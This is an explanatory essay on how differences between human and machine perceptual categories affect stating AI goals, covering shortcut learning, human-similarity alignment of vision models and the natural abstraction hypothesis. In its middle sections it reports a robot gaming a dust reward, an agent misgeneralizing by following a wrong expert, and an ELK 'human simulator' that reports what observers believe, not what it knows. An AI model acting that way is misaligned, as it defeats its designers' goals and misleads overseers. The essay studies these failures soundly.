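# When machines and people perceive different categories: the problem of stating goals in human concepts

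## How a goal stated in human terms depends on what a machine perceives

AI developers state most goals in ordinary human words, such as "pick the ripe fruit", "keep a safe distance from people" or "grasp the cup". Words like "ripe", "safe" and "cup" name categories that people recognise easily but find hard to define. A machine's sensors provide only measurements, such as a grid of brightness values from a camera or a pressure reading from a touch sensor, and the machine has to infer from these whether a fruit is ripe or a distance is safe. The goals it can pursue therefore depend on which differences between situations its perception preserves.

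In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists. AI researchers use the word for the set of objects, properties and categories in which a person or system describes the world. A grocer might describe a crate of fruit in terms of apples, bruises and prices, and a chemist in terms of sugars, acids and ethylene gas, and both descriptions can be correct. A perceptual ontology is the part of an ontology made up of the categories and distinctions that a person or system perceives in its sensory input. Problems can arise when people state a goal in their own ontology and a system with a different one has to carry it out.

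### From input to reward

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The list at each layer is the network's internal representation of the input. The last layer converts the representation it receives into a label, a score or an action. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the outputs score better. The network thereby learns to respond to some features (properties of the input such as colour, shape or texture) and to ignore others.

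In reinforcement learning, developers give a model its goal through a score. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they give positive feedback for desirable outputs and negative feedback for undesirable ones, and in one variant the feedback follows human preferences. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works for a robot. The robot's sensors give it observations of the world's state *s*, a function φ turns the observations into a representation, and a learned reward function assigns a number to that representation. The person teaching the robot perceives the world separately, through eyes and ears, and forms their own mental picture of the task. When the person corrects the robot, the correction depends on that mental picture, but the learning algorithm treats the correction as evidence about the robot's representation.

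A written rule such as "lift only ripe fruit" works the same way, since it needs a test for ripeness and that test has to use some representation. Some rewards don't depend on the robot's own perception, because a person can give them or a simulator can compute them from an exact record of the scene. But the robot's behaviour always depends on its perception, so even a flawless reward can only train behaviour based on information that φ keeps.

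### The expressibility condition

Let *h* be a human concept, treated as a function that gives every situation a value, such as 1 for ripe and 0 for unripe. The concept can be expressed over the perception φ if some function *g* recovers it, so that *h*(*s*) = *g*(φ(*s*)) for every situation *s*. Such a *g* exists exactly when the following condition holds:

If φ(*s*) = φ(*s′*), then *h*(*s*) = *h*(*s′*).

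In words, any two situations that φ maps to the same state must also have the same value of *h*. The condition is necessary because *g* takes only φ's output as input, so it must return the same value whenever that output is the same. It is also sufficient, because if it holds, each state that φ produces has a single value of *h*, and *g* can be the table that lists those values. The system can meet this condition without having a unit or a word for the concept.

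Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, point out that once a feedforward network maps two inputs to the same representation, no later stage can recover the difference. Vision scientists call such inputs metamers, which *MAME* defines as physically different stimuli that a given system, human or artificial, processes as equivalent. In human vision, for example, a screen shows yellow by mixing red and green light, and the eye cannot tell the mixture from pure yellow light.

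In reinforcement learning, the corresponding function is a state abstraction. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each merged state a weighted average of the rewards of the situations inside it. That average can be a poor summary. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example where the reward can't be stated accurately after two states are merged, because the right value depends on what happened earlier.

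How many errors a merger causes depends on the task. Suppose φ lumps together two situations that call for opposite actions, that the pair makes up a share *m* of all cases, and that a fraction *p* of those cases are of one kind. The system does best by always acting for the more common kind, which makes it err in a share *m* × min(*p*, 1 − *p*) of all cases. Huang (2026) derives this standard result in *Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* and notes that the error is greatest when the two kinds are equally common and zero when one never occurs. If the same action suits both situations, the merger causes no errors, so a perception can violate the condition for some concept and still be good enough for the task.

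### A robot that picks ripe fruit

Suppose a robot must pick only ripe fruit. Its training set holds 500 red, soft fruits, all ripe, and 500 green, hard ones, all unripe. In the orchard, all four combinations of colour and softness are equally common, and a fruit is ripe exactly when it is soft.

| Fruit | Number in training | Share in use | Ripe? | Action under "pick red" | Action under "pick soft" |
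|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, soft | 500 | 25% | Yes | Pick | Pick |
| Red, hard | 0 | 25% | No | Pick (wrong) | Leave |
| Green, soft | 0 | 25% | Yes | Leave (wrong) | Pick |
| Green, hard | 500 | 25% | No | Leave | Leave |

The rules "pick soft" and "pick red" both score 100% in training. In use, "pick soft" still scores 100%, but "pick red" falls to 50%. Redness is a proxy, a feature that coincides with the intended goal in training but may not do so later.

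A robot that senses only colour is worse off than one that happens to follow the wrong rule. It has two perceptual states, red and green, and each mixes ripe and unripe fruit in equal parts. Each state covers half the fruit and contributes an error of ½ × ½, or a quarter, so the total error is one half, the same as guessing at random. With a reward of +1 for a ripe fruit and −1 for an unripe one, the average reward for picking is zero in both states, and no other reward scheme can supply the missing information. Yet this robot also had a perfect training score, because the training set contained no red, hard fruit, which would have revealed the problem. In an orchard where 90% of red fruit and 10% of green fruit is ripe, the same robot would err only a tenth of the time.

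### Three ways to go wrong

The colour-only robot cannot perceive the distinction, so it needs a new sensor or a representation that retains more information. Good sensors do not guarantee such a representation, because training can also discard information. *Bad Habits* (2023) warns that learned representations can contain too little information and so fail to distinguish between different states.

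A robot with both a camera and a touch sensor can detect softness but still fail if it doesn't learn to use it. "Soft" and "red" fit the training set equally well, so which one the robot learns depends on the learning algorithm's biases. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built training sets like the fruit example, with several cues that each predicted the label perfectly, and then tested networks on the combinations they had left out. On images of simple shapes in three classes, the networks relied on colour far more than on the other cues. Two of the three network types relied on it so heavily that their accuracy on the other cues dropped to one third, which is chance for three classes. Chance for two classes is one half, which is the figure for "pick red".

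Part of the reason is how easily a network can extract a feature, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably the feature indicates the label. When two features were equally predictive, their networks relied more on the more available one, and they could even favour a less predictive feature if it was sufficiently more available. In one test, a standard image network relied on the colour of a larger object although the colour of a smaller one was the better guide to the label. A few red, hard fruits in the training set would break the tie between the two rules, but this evidence suggests they might not always be enough.

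*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates what a representation contains from what a classifier learns to use. The researchers froze a range of image encoders, laid textures over photographs of ten kinds of object, and trained simple classifiers on the encoders' output. When the texture matched the object no more often than chance in training, the classifiers named the object correctly in 56.9% of test images where the two cues conflicted. When the texture always matched in training, they did so in only 11.4% and followed the texture in 85.5%. The encoders were the same in both conditions, so the information about the object was available, but the classifiers relied on texture instead. Counterexamples in training helped considerably, keeping accuracy at 44.9% when the texture matched in 75% of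 training images. The benefit was easily lost in networks trained from scratch, where one further pass over data with a highly predictive texture cut accuracy on conflicting images from 30.5% to 4.7%.

The remaining failure comes from the person who gives the labels. Suppose the training set holds 250 fruits of each of the four kinds and the robot senses both colour and softness, but the labeller works from photographs and marks every red fruit as ripe. "Pick red" now agrees with all 1,000 labels and "pick soft" with only 500. Training correctly selects the rule that fits the labels, "pick red", and the robot is right about ripeness half the time. Adding more fruit labelled by the same person would reinforce the mistake.

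Such a robot may have better information about the fruit than its labeller does. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report what it knows, including what its questioners cannot check. Researchers imagine adding a component, called a reporter, that answers questions about the situation. One kind of reporter, a direct translator, maps the robot's own model of the situation into human concepts, so it answers that a red, hard fruit is not ripe. Another kind, a human simulator, answers with what a human observer would believe, so it answers that the fruit is ripe and agrees with all the labeller's marks. The underlying problem is ontology identification, which means finding what a human concept corresponds to inside a system's own model of the world. If the robot models fruit in terms of cell walls and sugar content, somebody has to find out which combination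 of these amounts to "ripe".

### Reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization

A reward is misspecified when it scores some outcomes differently from what its author wanted. Bobu and colleagues cite the standard example of a robot rewarded for each bit of dust it sweeps up, whose best policy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again. The reward counts the dust collected but doesn't penalize adding dust to the floor. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts such errors into wrong weights, too narrow a scope, and wrong ontology, where the proxy and the true reward use different criteria for the same concept. In a reward for handling fruit, overvaluing speed would be an error of weights, checking only the top layer of a crate would be an error of scope, and rewarding redness instead of ripeness would be an error of ontology.

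Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied an existing agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a set order alongside an expert that already knew the order. The reward was never for following the expert, but when they swapped the expert for one that took the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and incurred repeated penalties. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of capability rather than goal misgeneralization.

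Their definition also requires that the system could do the intended task in the new setting with a little tuning. By this definition, a fruit-picking robot that can feel softness but follows colour has misgeneralized, provided its training reward was right. A robot that perceives only colour has not misgeneralized, because no amount of tuning will let it find soft fruit.

Papers use these terms differently. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and near relatives of reward hacking, the exploitation of a flawed reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes misspecification from misgeneralization and adds that both can occur at once. It can be hard to tell the two apart from training records alone. In the original fruit example, a reward for redness and a reward for ripeness would have been identical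 on all 1,000 fruits. They would have differed only on red, hard fruit and green, soft fruit, and training included neither.

### Concepts before values

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) conclude from problems like this that people and AI systems must align their concepts before they can align their values. People disagree about values, often violently, but they see the world in largely similar ways, so they can at least argue about the same things. When concepts differ, even simple questions of value become hard to settle. For example, a young child believes that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one containing the same amount, so the child and an adult will have trouble agreeing on a fair share.

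People and machines can use the same word without sharing a concept. Rane and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and the speaker's behaviour fits all of them. Rane and colleagues see the same gap in a classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. They add that feedback from human raters, the usual way of steering language models, works on behaviour, and that nobody knows whether it also produces human-like concepts. They propose grounding words in several senses at once, letting systems adjust their concepts in conversation, and basing the standard for "same concept" on experiments that test how well people understand each other.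 People also shift between concepts as they act. They plan using a simplified picture of the situation, called a construal, and *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that a system that ignores construals can misread what a person wants.

The 2024 paper argues for its thesis from examples but does not test it. The thesis also requires more than the expressibility condition does. A fruit-picking machine needs perception that distinguishes ripe fruit from unripe and training that ties the goal to that difference, but it doesn't need a human-like concept of ripeness. Shared concepts would make that training much easier, since a person's words would then refer to concepts the system already has.

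General similarity between two systems also doesn't guarantee that they share the distinction that matters. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems judge the same things to be similar. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes how researchers score it by taking measurements from both systems, inferring a representation for each, and comparing the two to compute a single number. A person and a robot could earn a high score by agreeing closely about the size, shape and colour of fruit, yet still disagree about its softness.

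Feather and colleagues found evidence against the expectation that capable systems will come to share our concepts because they learn from the same world and face similar tasks. They tested a version of it for perception, that training a network to recognise objects or speech might produce the same insensitivity to irrelevant detail that human senses have. They adjusted random noise until a network's internal state nearly matched its state for a natural image or sound, then asked people to recognise the result. For ten vision networks, people's recognition fell to near chance when the noise was matched at the latest stages, although the networks classified it just as they classified the originals. At those stages, a dog and a patch of noise can therefore produce almost the same state. This does not strictly break the expressibility condition, which concerns identical states, but it leaves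 very little from which to recover what a person would call a dog. Such inputs rarely occur by accident, so the practical effect may be small until something searches for them. The mismatch also seems to come partly from the quirks of individual networks, since *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that people recognise such images more easily when they match several networks at once.

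## The odd-one-out test: how vision models group objects differently from people

Feather and colleagues' metamers were synthetic images, but ordinary photographs also reveal differences between human and machine categories. Cognitive scientists can find these differences with a simple odd-one-out test, in which a person looks at three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the other two. The person doesn't have to name a category or rate similarity on a scale. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake. People reliably pick the cake, which shows that they find the tapir and the sheep more alike than either of the other pairs.

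### How single choices become a map

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, worked with THINGS, a public dataset of 4.7 million such choices. It covers photographs of 1,854 objects and the answers of 12,340 people. Those objects can form more than a billion different triplets, so the choices cover less than half a percent of them. Researchers fill in the rest by fitting a map. They give each object a list of numbers and score the similarity of two objects by multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the products. Then they adjust the numbers until the scores predict what people chose. If *S*(*a*, *b*) is the similarity of objects *a* and *b*, the predicted probability that a person picks *c* as the odd one out is

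exp *S*(*a*, *b*) / [exp *S*(*a*, *b*) + exp *S*(*a*, *c*) + exp *S*(*b*, *c*)].

If the three pairs have similarities of 3, 2 and 1, the probabilities of the three possible answers are 67%, 24% and 9%. The finished map gives a similarity for all 1.7 million pairs of objects, including pairs that no participant saw together.

To give a vision model the same test, researchers feed it the three images, extract its representation of each near the output, and compute the three similarities in the same way. The model's choice is the image outside the most similar pair, and its score is the share of triplets on which this choice matches the human one. Guessing would score 33.3%. A model cannot score 100% because people disagree with each other about a third of the time on randomly chosen triplets. Researchers therefore use the rate at which people match each other, 66.7% for THINGS, as a benchmark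 called the noise ceiling.

### Where vision models depart from people

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested models that differed in size, training data and training method. The preprint of the same title (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) lists each model's score. Before any adjustment, scores on THINGS ranged from 34.8%, barely above chance, to 51.2%. Models differed from people even on some triplets where people strongly agree. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, grouping the two mammals. Most of the models picked the cat, so their representations placed the fox and the starfish closest together. Lampinen and Greff attribute this to superficial features such as background colour and texture.

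Vision researchers knew long before 2025 that image classifiers rely on texture. Robbins, in *AI's vision problem*, illustrates this with a photograph of a hairless Sphynx cat, which many systems would mistake for an elephant. A system that gave more weight to shape might mistake the cat for a tiger, but probably not for an elephant. Experiments by Park and colleagues showed that the reliance on texture depends partly on training. The odd-one-out results concern how a model arranges whole categories relative to each other, which is a broader matter than the cue it uses to assign a single label.

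To find out where the arrangement goes wrong, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new dataset, Levels, of judgments from 473 people, with five people judging each triplet. The three images in a triplet come from three different categories, from a single category, or, in boundary triplets, from two categories, with two images sharing one. People took a median of 2.0 seconds to answer the boundary triplets and just over 3 seconds for the others.

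The largest of the ordinary classifiers learned to sort the photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection, into 1,000 categories. It matched people on 93.7% of boundary triplets but only 35.5% of triplets from three categories. Two smaller versions scored 36.1% and 40.1% on the three-category triplets, so the mismatch grew slightly with size. This mismatch probably arises because a classifier's training score depends only on whether the label is right, so training rewards the network for separating lizards from leaves but not for placing lizards nearer to dogs than to leaves. In the medium-sized classifier, images of lizards lay close to some plants and fruits that resembled them in texture, colour or background.

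Models that also learn from language do better. Muttenthaler and colleagues asked two of Google's multimodal models, which take in both images and text, which of three images was least similar to the others. On three-category triplets, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched people 55.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.3%, just below the 61.9% rate at which one person matches the others. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the gap between them suggests that newer ones may score higher. The comparison with pure vision models is also loose, because a multimodal model can use everything it has learned from text when it writes an answer, while the vision models' scores come straight from their representations.

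Labelling accuracy does not reveal such differences. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, compared the mistakes that people and image classifiers make, and how these change with task difficulty. Even classifiers that were more accurate than people overall made significantly and consistently different mistakes. A simple method of combining human and AI answers outperformed people alone, AI alone and teams of AI models. Combining answers can only help in this way if the person and the model make different mistakes. Suppose a person mislabels 10 images in 100 and a model mislabels 6. If the two sets don't overlap, at least one of them is right about every image, but if the model's 6 are all among the person's 10, the person cannot correct any of them.

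### Retraining models on simulated human judgments

THINGS has too few images for correcting vision models by retraining them on it directly. When Muttenthaler and colleagues tried this, the models overfitted, adapting to those particular pictures at the expense of others. In almost every case they became worse at recognising ImageNet categories from a single example. The researchers therefore used the human judgments to adjust one model lightly, then used that model as a stand-in for people.

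The stand-in, or teacher, was SigLIP-So400m, a model trained to match images with text. The researchers froze it and fitted a linear map from each representation *x* to *Wx* + *b*. A penalty kept the matrix *W* close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so images that were close together mostly stayed close. They trained the map to match an estimate of how people would divide among the three answers, rather than the one recorded answer, so the teacher also learned where people are unsure. Its score on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.

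The researchers then sorted 1.28 million ImageNet photographs into 500 clusters according to the teacher's representations, and drew triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another. For each of 10 million triplets, the teacher assigned each image a probability of being the odd one out. The researchers call the resulting dataset AligNet.

Finally, they retrained other vision models, the students, to reproduce these probabilities. If the teacher's three probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ and the student's are *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃, the loss for a triplet is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ). It is zero when the two sets match and grows as they differ more. An added penalty kept the student's weights near their starting values, to preserve what it had already learned.

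The table shows how often each model matched the majority of people on Levels, in percent, before and after retraining. The last row shows how often one person matched the majority of the others.

| Model | Original training | Three categories | Within one category | Category boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | Labelling images | 35.5 → 68.6 | 40.8 → 59.5 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| CapPa | Writing captions | 43.0 → 66.1 | 49.4 → 60.2 | 70.4 → 93.1 |
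| SigLIP (base size) | Matching images with text | 46.9 → 68.5 | 53.4 → 60.9 | 82.0 → 93.8 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 57.4 → 68.6 | 57.7 → 62.2 | 89.7 → 93.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (not retrained) | Images and text | 61.3 | 61.3 | 89.9 |
| One person | | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

Most of the improvement came on three-category triplets, where the retrained models scored above the human figure. This was possible because a model that always gives the typical answer matches a majority more often than a typical individual does. Suppose 60% of people would pick the starfish in a triplet and 40% the fox. A majority of five people will then favour the starfish 68% of the time, so a model that always picks it will score 68%, although any one person picks it only 60% of the time.

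Retraining also brought the models' uncertainty closer to people's. On triplets of images from three categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose to about 0.5, from between −0.01 and 0.18 before retraining.

The models also improved on ordinary vision tasks. With one labelled example per category, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. Every model improved on tests that use different subtypes for training and testing, such as training on Dalmatians and schnauzers and testing on poodles and German shepherds. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, the gains averaged 5.6 percentage points and reached 9.5. Results were mixed on blurred or noisy images and artistic renderings, where the SigLIP models got slightly worse.

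Human judgments account for only part of these gains. Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with the original SigLIP as teacher, without the map they had fitted to people's choices. The students still gained most of the improvement in learning from few examples, and the human-fitted teacher added a small but statistically significant amount. The human data mattered more for grouping. On three-category triplets, the unfitted teacher raised the medium-sized classifier's score from 36.1% to 56.2%, while the human-fitted one raised it to 67.7%. The unfitted teacher lowered DINOv2's score from 57.4% to 49.4%.

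Another of their comparisons helps distinguish missing information from information that is present but badly arranged. A linear map on top of a frozen model can reweight and mix the information in the model's representation but cannot add any. Such a map alone raised the base-size SigLIP's three-category score to 68.2%, almost as high as full retraining did, while the large classifier reached only 41.8% with one. The image–text model evidently contained the broad distinctions that people use, but the classifier either lacked them or stored them in a form that the map could not recover.

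The benefit also seems to depend on which objects the human data cover. Retraining improved agreement with older human ratings of similarity among animals and among cars, but made no clear difference for fruits, vegetables and furniture. The researchers suspect that THINGS contains too few of these objects. A fruit-picking robot might gain little from AligNet unless people first supplied more judgments about fruit. Muttenthaler and colleagues also point out that human judgments contain errors and may vary between individuals and cultures, so perfect agreement with them is not always desirable.

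### What else produces human-like grouping

A network can also come closer to human groupings without being trained to match people's similarity judgments. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) achieved this by making the training labels much coarser. They took an existing network, such as the image–text model CLIP, and found the direction in its representation along which ImageNet's images vary most. Splitting the images at the median along this direction gives two classes. Adding a split along the direction with the next most variation gives four, and *n* splits give 2ⁿ. They then trained hundreds of networks from scratch to sort images into between 2 and 64 such classes.

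Each network's score was how well its ranking of object pairs, from most to least similar, correlated with the ranking in a human map built from THINGS. A simple network trained on eight classes from CLIP beat the same network trained on the usual 1,000 categories. It also beat every ready-made model in the comparison, including much larger ones. It was closer to people than the 1,000-category network for 82% of the 1,854 objects. A network given coarse training on only 10,000 images, about 1% of the total, still outscored the 1,000-category network trained on all of them.

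A label chosen from eight carries at most three bits, but the choice of classes can add far more information, because CLIP had already learned from text which differences matter. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge this. They also tried eight handmade classes that combined three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. These worked slightly less well than the classes from CLIP, but still matched human similarity judgments better than the 1,000 categories did. Coarseness alone is not enough, though, because networks trained on classes derived from raw pixels matched activity in higher visual areas of the brain less well than an untrained network did.

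These results fit poorly with an earlier explanation. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that networks trained on Ecoset, an image collection with 565 categories, matched people poorly, and they thought the most likely reason was that it had fewer categories. But in their own figures for three-category triplets, three of four network types did better with Ecoset than with ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. ImageNet had its clearest advantage on boundary triplets. Training on many narrow categories may therefore help a network draw boundaries without helping it relate the categories to each other, although the two collections also differ in their images. Since people need both abilities, Mehta and Bonner suggest starting with coarse categories and adding finer ones later.

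Demircan, Binz and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations*, trained a network for flexibility instead. They argue that human representations have to serve tasks that nobody can foresee. For example, an apple's colour may matter to someone painting it, while a hungry person may care that it is a fruit. To create a similar variety of tasks, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal state into many mostly interpretable features. They extracted features such as "fabric items" and "small animals" from CLIP and turned each into a task. A second network saw a series of images and predicted whether each one had the feature, receiving the correct answer before the next image. Because the feature changed from series to series, the network had to become good at learning new rules from a few examples, which is known as meta-learning.

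The researchers kept only the linear map that this network applied to each image's representation, and tested it with four existing image encoders. The map improved predictions of people's choices on THINGS for all four encoders, and on Levels in 11 of 12 comparisons. It also helped predict how people learn a hidden rule for sorting images, such as whether an object belongs in a kitchen. In a task where people learned which of two images would earn more reward, the map helped with two encoders and made no meaningful difference for the other two.

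A control network that trained on the same tasks but did not have to work out the rule from examples did worse in most comparisons. So did networks whose tasks came from simpler features, such as textures and repeated patterns. The experiments support meta-learning as a cause, at least when the tasks concern high-level concepts. The training used no human similarity judgments, but human concepts could have entered through CLIP's features, as they could in the work on coarse labels.

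All of these methods give each image one fixed place on a map, whereas people regroup things to suit the occasion. In Robbins's example, a coffee mug goes wherever it fits in a moving box, but next to the other drinkware in a cupboard. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, therefore made similarity depend on a context image *c*. A small network turns *c* into a matrix *A*(*c*), and the similarity of two images with representations *x* and *y* becomes

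*S*(*x*, *y* | *c*) = *x*ᵀ *A*(*c*) *y*,

so the context determines how much each feature counts. Their example is a triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model without context picked the dog, which leaves two vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, a person picked the canoe, which leaves two pictures containing animals, and the context-sensitive model made the same choice.

Across six models, adding context raised scores roughly 7 to 10 percentage points above what a fixed map could achieve. The original SigLIP scored 47.1% unaided, 58.2% with a fixed map fitted to the new data, and 68.2% with context. A version already retrained on AligNet scored 57.1%, 59.5% and 68.5% under the same three conditions, so context still helped after retraining.

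The way the test was built probably favours the context-sensitive models. In the original experiment, people saw eight images around a central one and chose the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues formed triplets from the two chosen images and each rejected one, counted the rejected image as the odd one out, and used the central image as context. Because the participants had compared each image with the central one, a model that never receives the central image lacks the basis for their answers.

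### When a good fit misleads

Some of these scores come from models that researchers first fitted to human choices. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) show that such fitting can hide the differences a comparison should reveal. They fitted linear maps on top of 20 vision models, using 4.5 million judgments from THINGS. They then used one fitted model at a time to generate artificial choices, with as much randomness as people show, and fitted all 20 models again to those choices. Because they knew which model had produced the data, they could check whether that model predicted the choices best.

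The comparison often failed to identify the model that had generated the artificial choices. It was correct less than 20% of the time with a few thousand choices and less than half the time with 100,000. Even with 4.2 million choices, its accuracy stayed below 80%, compared with 5% for guessing. Adding ten more models lowered accuracy to about 70%, and equalising the number of adjustable parameters did not help. The comparison repeatedly selected one version of CLIP for data that other models had generated. More restricted maps made the source easier to identify but predicted real people's choices less well.

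This objection doesn't apply to the low scores of unmodified vision models, which involve no fitting. Mehta and Bonner also compared representations without fitting them to people, and Demircan and colleagues learned their map without human choices. The objection applies most directly to the AligNet teacher and the context-sensitive models. Their high scores show that some rearrangement of a model's features predicts people's choices, but not that the model itself grouped things as people do.

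The best evidence about the retrained students comes from a test on images where two candidate models disagree, as Avitan and Golan recommend. Muttenthaler and colleagues took one student of the human-fitted teacher and one of the unfitted teacher, and found 200 pairs of images that the two students represented most differently. Forty-nine new participants rated how similar the images in each pair were in content. Their ratings correlated at 0.64 with the similarities from the human-fitted teacher's student and at −0.12 with those from the other student.

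### From similarity to goals

All these studies measure which things people and models treat as alike, but none trains an agent to pursue a goal and then checks what it pursues. Even in the reward-learning task, people made the choices and the models only predicted them. A model could therefore score well on every test here and still pursue the wrong thing.

A poor score doesn't necessarily make a goal unusable either. The large classifier scored 94% on category boundaries, so it could probably support an instruction to fetch a lemon, even though it scored near chance on how lemons relate to other things. That weakness would matter more if someone taught a robot to avoid animals using only examples of dogs and cats. Those examples don't show whether the robot should avoid lizards, so its behaviour may depend on whether its representation places lizards nearer to dogs or to plants. The AligNet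 results on single examples and unfamiliar dog breeds show that rearranging a representation can change how a model applies a label to new cases. A learned reward might generalise in a similar way, but testing that would require experiments on agents.

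## Whether separately trained networks arrive at the same concepts

AligNet brought vision models closer to people by retraining them. Such corrections would matter less if the mismatch shrank by itself as AI systems improved, because people could state goals in their own words and expect a capable system to already have the matching concepts. Two hypotheses give reasons to expect the mismatch to shrink, one based on how the physical world works and the other on how networks learn.

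### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. The hypothesis combines three claims: that a short summary of a physical system usually captures everything about it that matters far away, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same concepts.

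A box of gas shows why such summaries might exist. The molecules collide so often that a small uncertainty about their starting positions soon makes it impossible to predict where a given molecule will be. Anything still predictable about the gas depends on its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Any system that predicts how the gas pushes on a piston needs these quantities, whatever its design. Similarly, a gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but the next gear responds only to its angle of rotation.

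If the hypothesis is true, concepts should be easy to point to. Wentworth argues in the comments on the post that natural abstractions have gaps between them, so no other abstraction lies arbitrarily close to the intended one. This would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. If a robot's concepts had the same gaps, a few ripe fruits might be enough to show it what "ripe" means. But the argument only works if both sides already have the concept. Wentworth gives the example of a prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island, whose members have never encountered snow and have no concept of it.

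Commenters on the post doubted that abstractions are unique, even if many are useful. Human cultures and academic fields describe the same world in different concepts, although all humans have similar brains. For example, traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia steer by picturing a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, even though it sometimes doesn't exist. Another commenter expected "tree" to be a more natural concept than "justice", because ideas about justice depend partly on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history.

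*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* makes a similar distinction for advanced AI. It predicts that concepts of things people can perceive, such as dogs and chairs, will stay close to human ones, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. Theoretical concepts are more likely to differ, since scientists keep replacing their own. Concepts such as "pawn" make sense only to someone who already has the purpose they serve, in this case playing chess. By this reasoning, "cup" and "fruit" are fairly reliable words to use in a goal, while "ripe" and "safe" are less so because they depend on what people want to eat and what can hurt them.

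Wentworth described the hypothesis as an empirical claim and said the tools to test it did not yet exist. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of alignment research, lists later theoretical work by Wentworth and David Lorell on hidden variables that stay stable across ontologies. Most evidence from real neural networks concerns a related hypothesis.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

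*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks that model them well enough should end up with similar models of the world behind them.

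Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect separately trained networks to develop similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than work well for one, so training on more tasks leaves less room for networks to differ. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best solution if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, so large networks don't use their extra capacity for complicated and idiosyncratic ones.

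They also worked out what the shared representation would be in an idealised world made up of discrete events. Let *P*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that events *a* and *b* occur close together. The pointwise mutual information of the two events,

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))],

measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If each has a probability of 10%, chance would put them together 1% of the time. If they actually occur together 5% of the time, their PMI is log 5, or about 1.6.

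In contrastive learning, a common training method, a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur together from pairs drawn at random. Under ideal conditions, the similarity between the representations of two observations equals their pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance, plus a constant. If each event has its own picture and its own word, the pictures occur together exactly as often as the corresponding words, so a vision network and a language network will learn the same similarities without training on each other's data. Huh and colleagues found some evidence for this in colour, where similarities learned from text alone and from images alone both roughly match human colour perception.

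The derivation fails when the recording loses information. The colour-only robot's sensor gives the same reading for soft and hard red fruit, so training alone cannot make its similarities match those of a robot that also senses softness. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that two systems can agree only as far as the information in their inputs overlaps. In a preliminary test, language models agreed more closely with vision models when the captions described the pictures in more detail.

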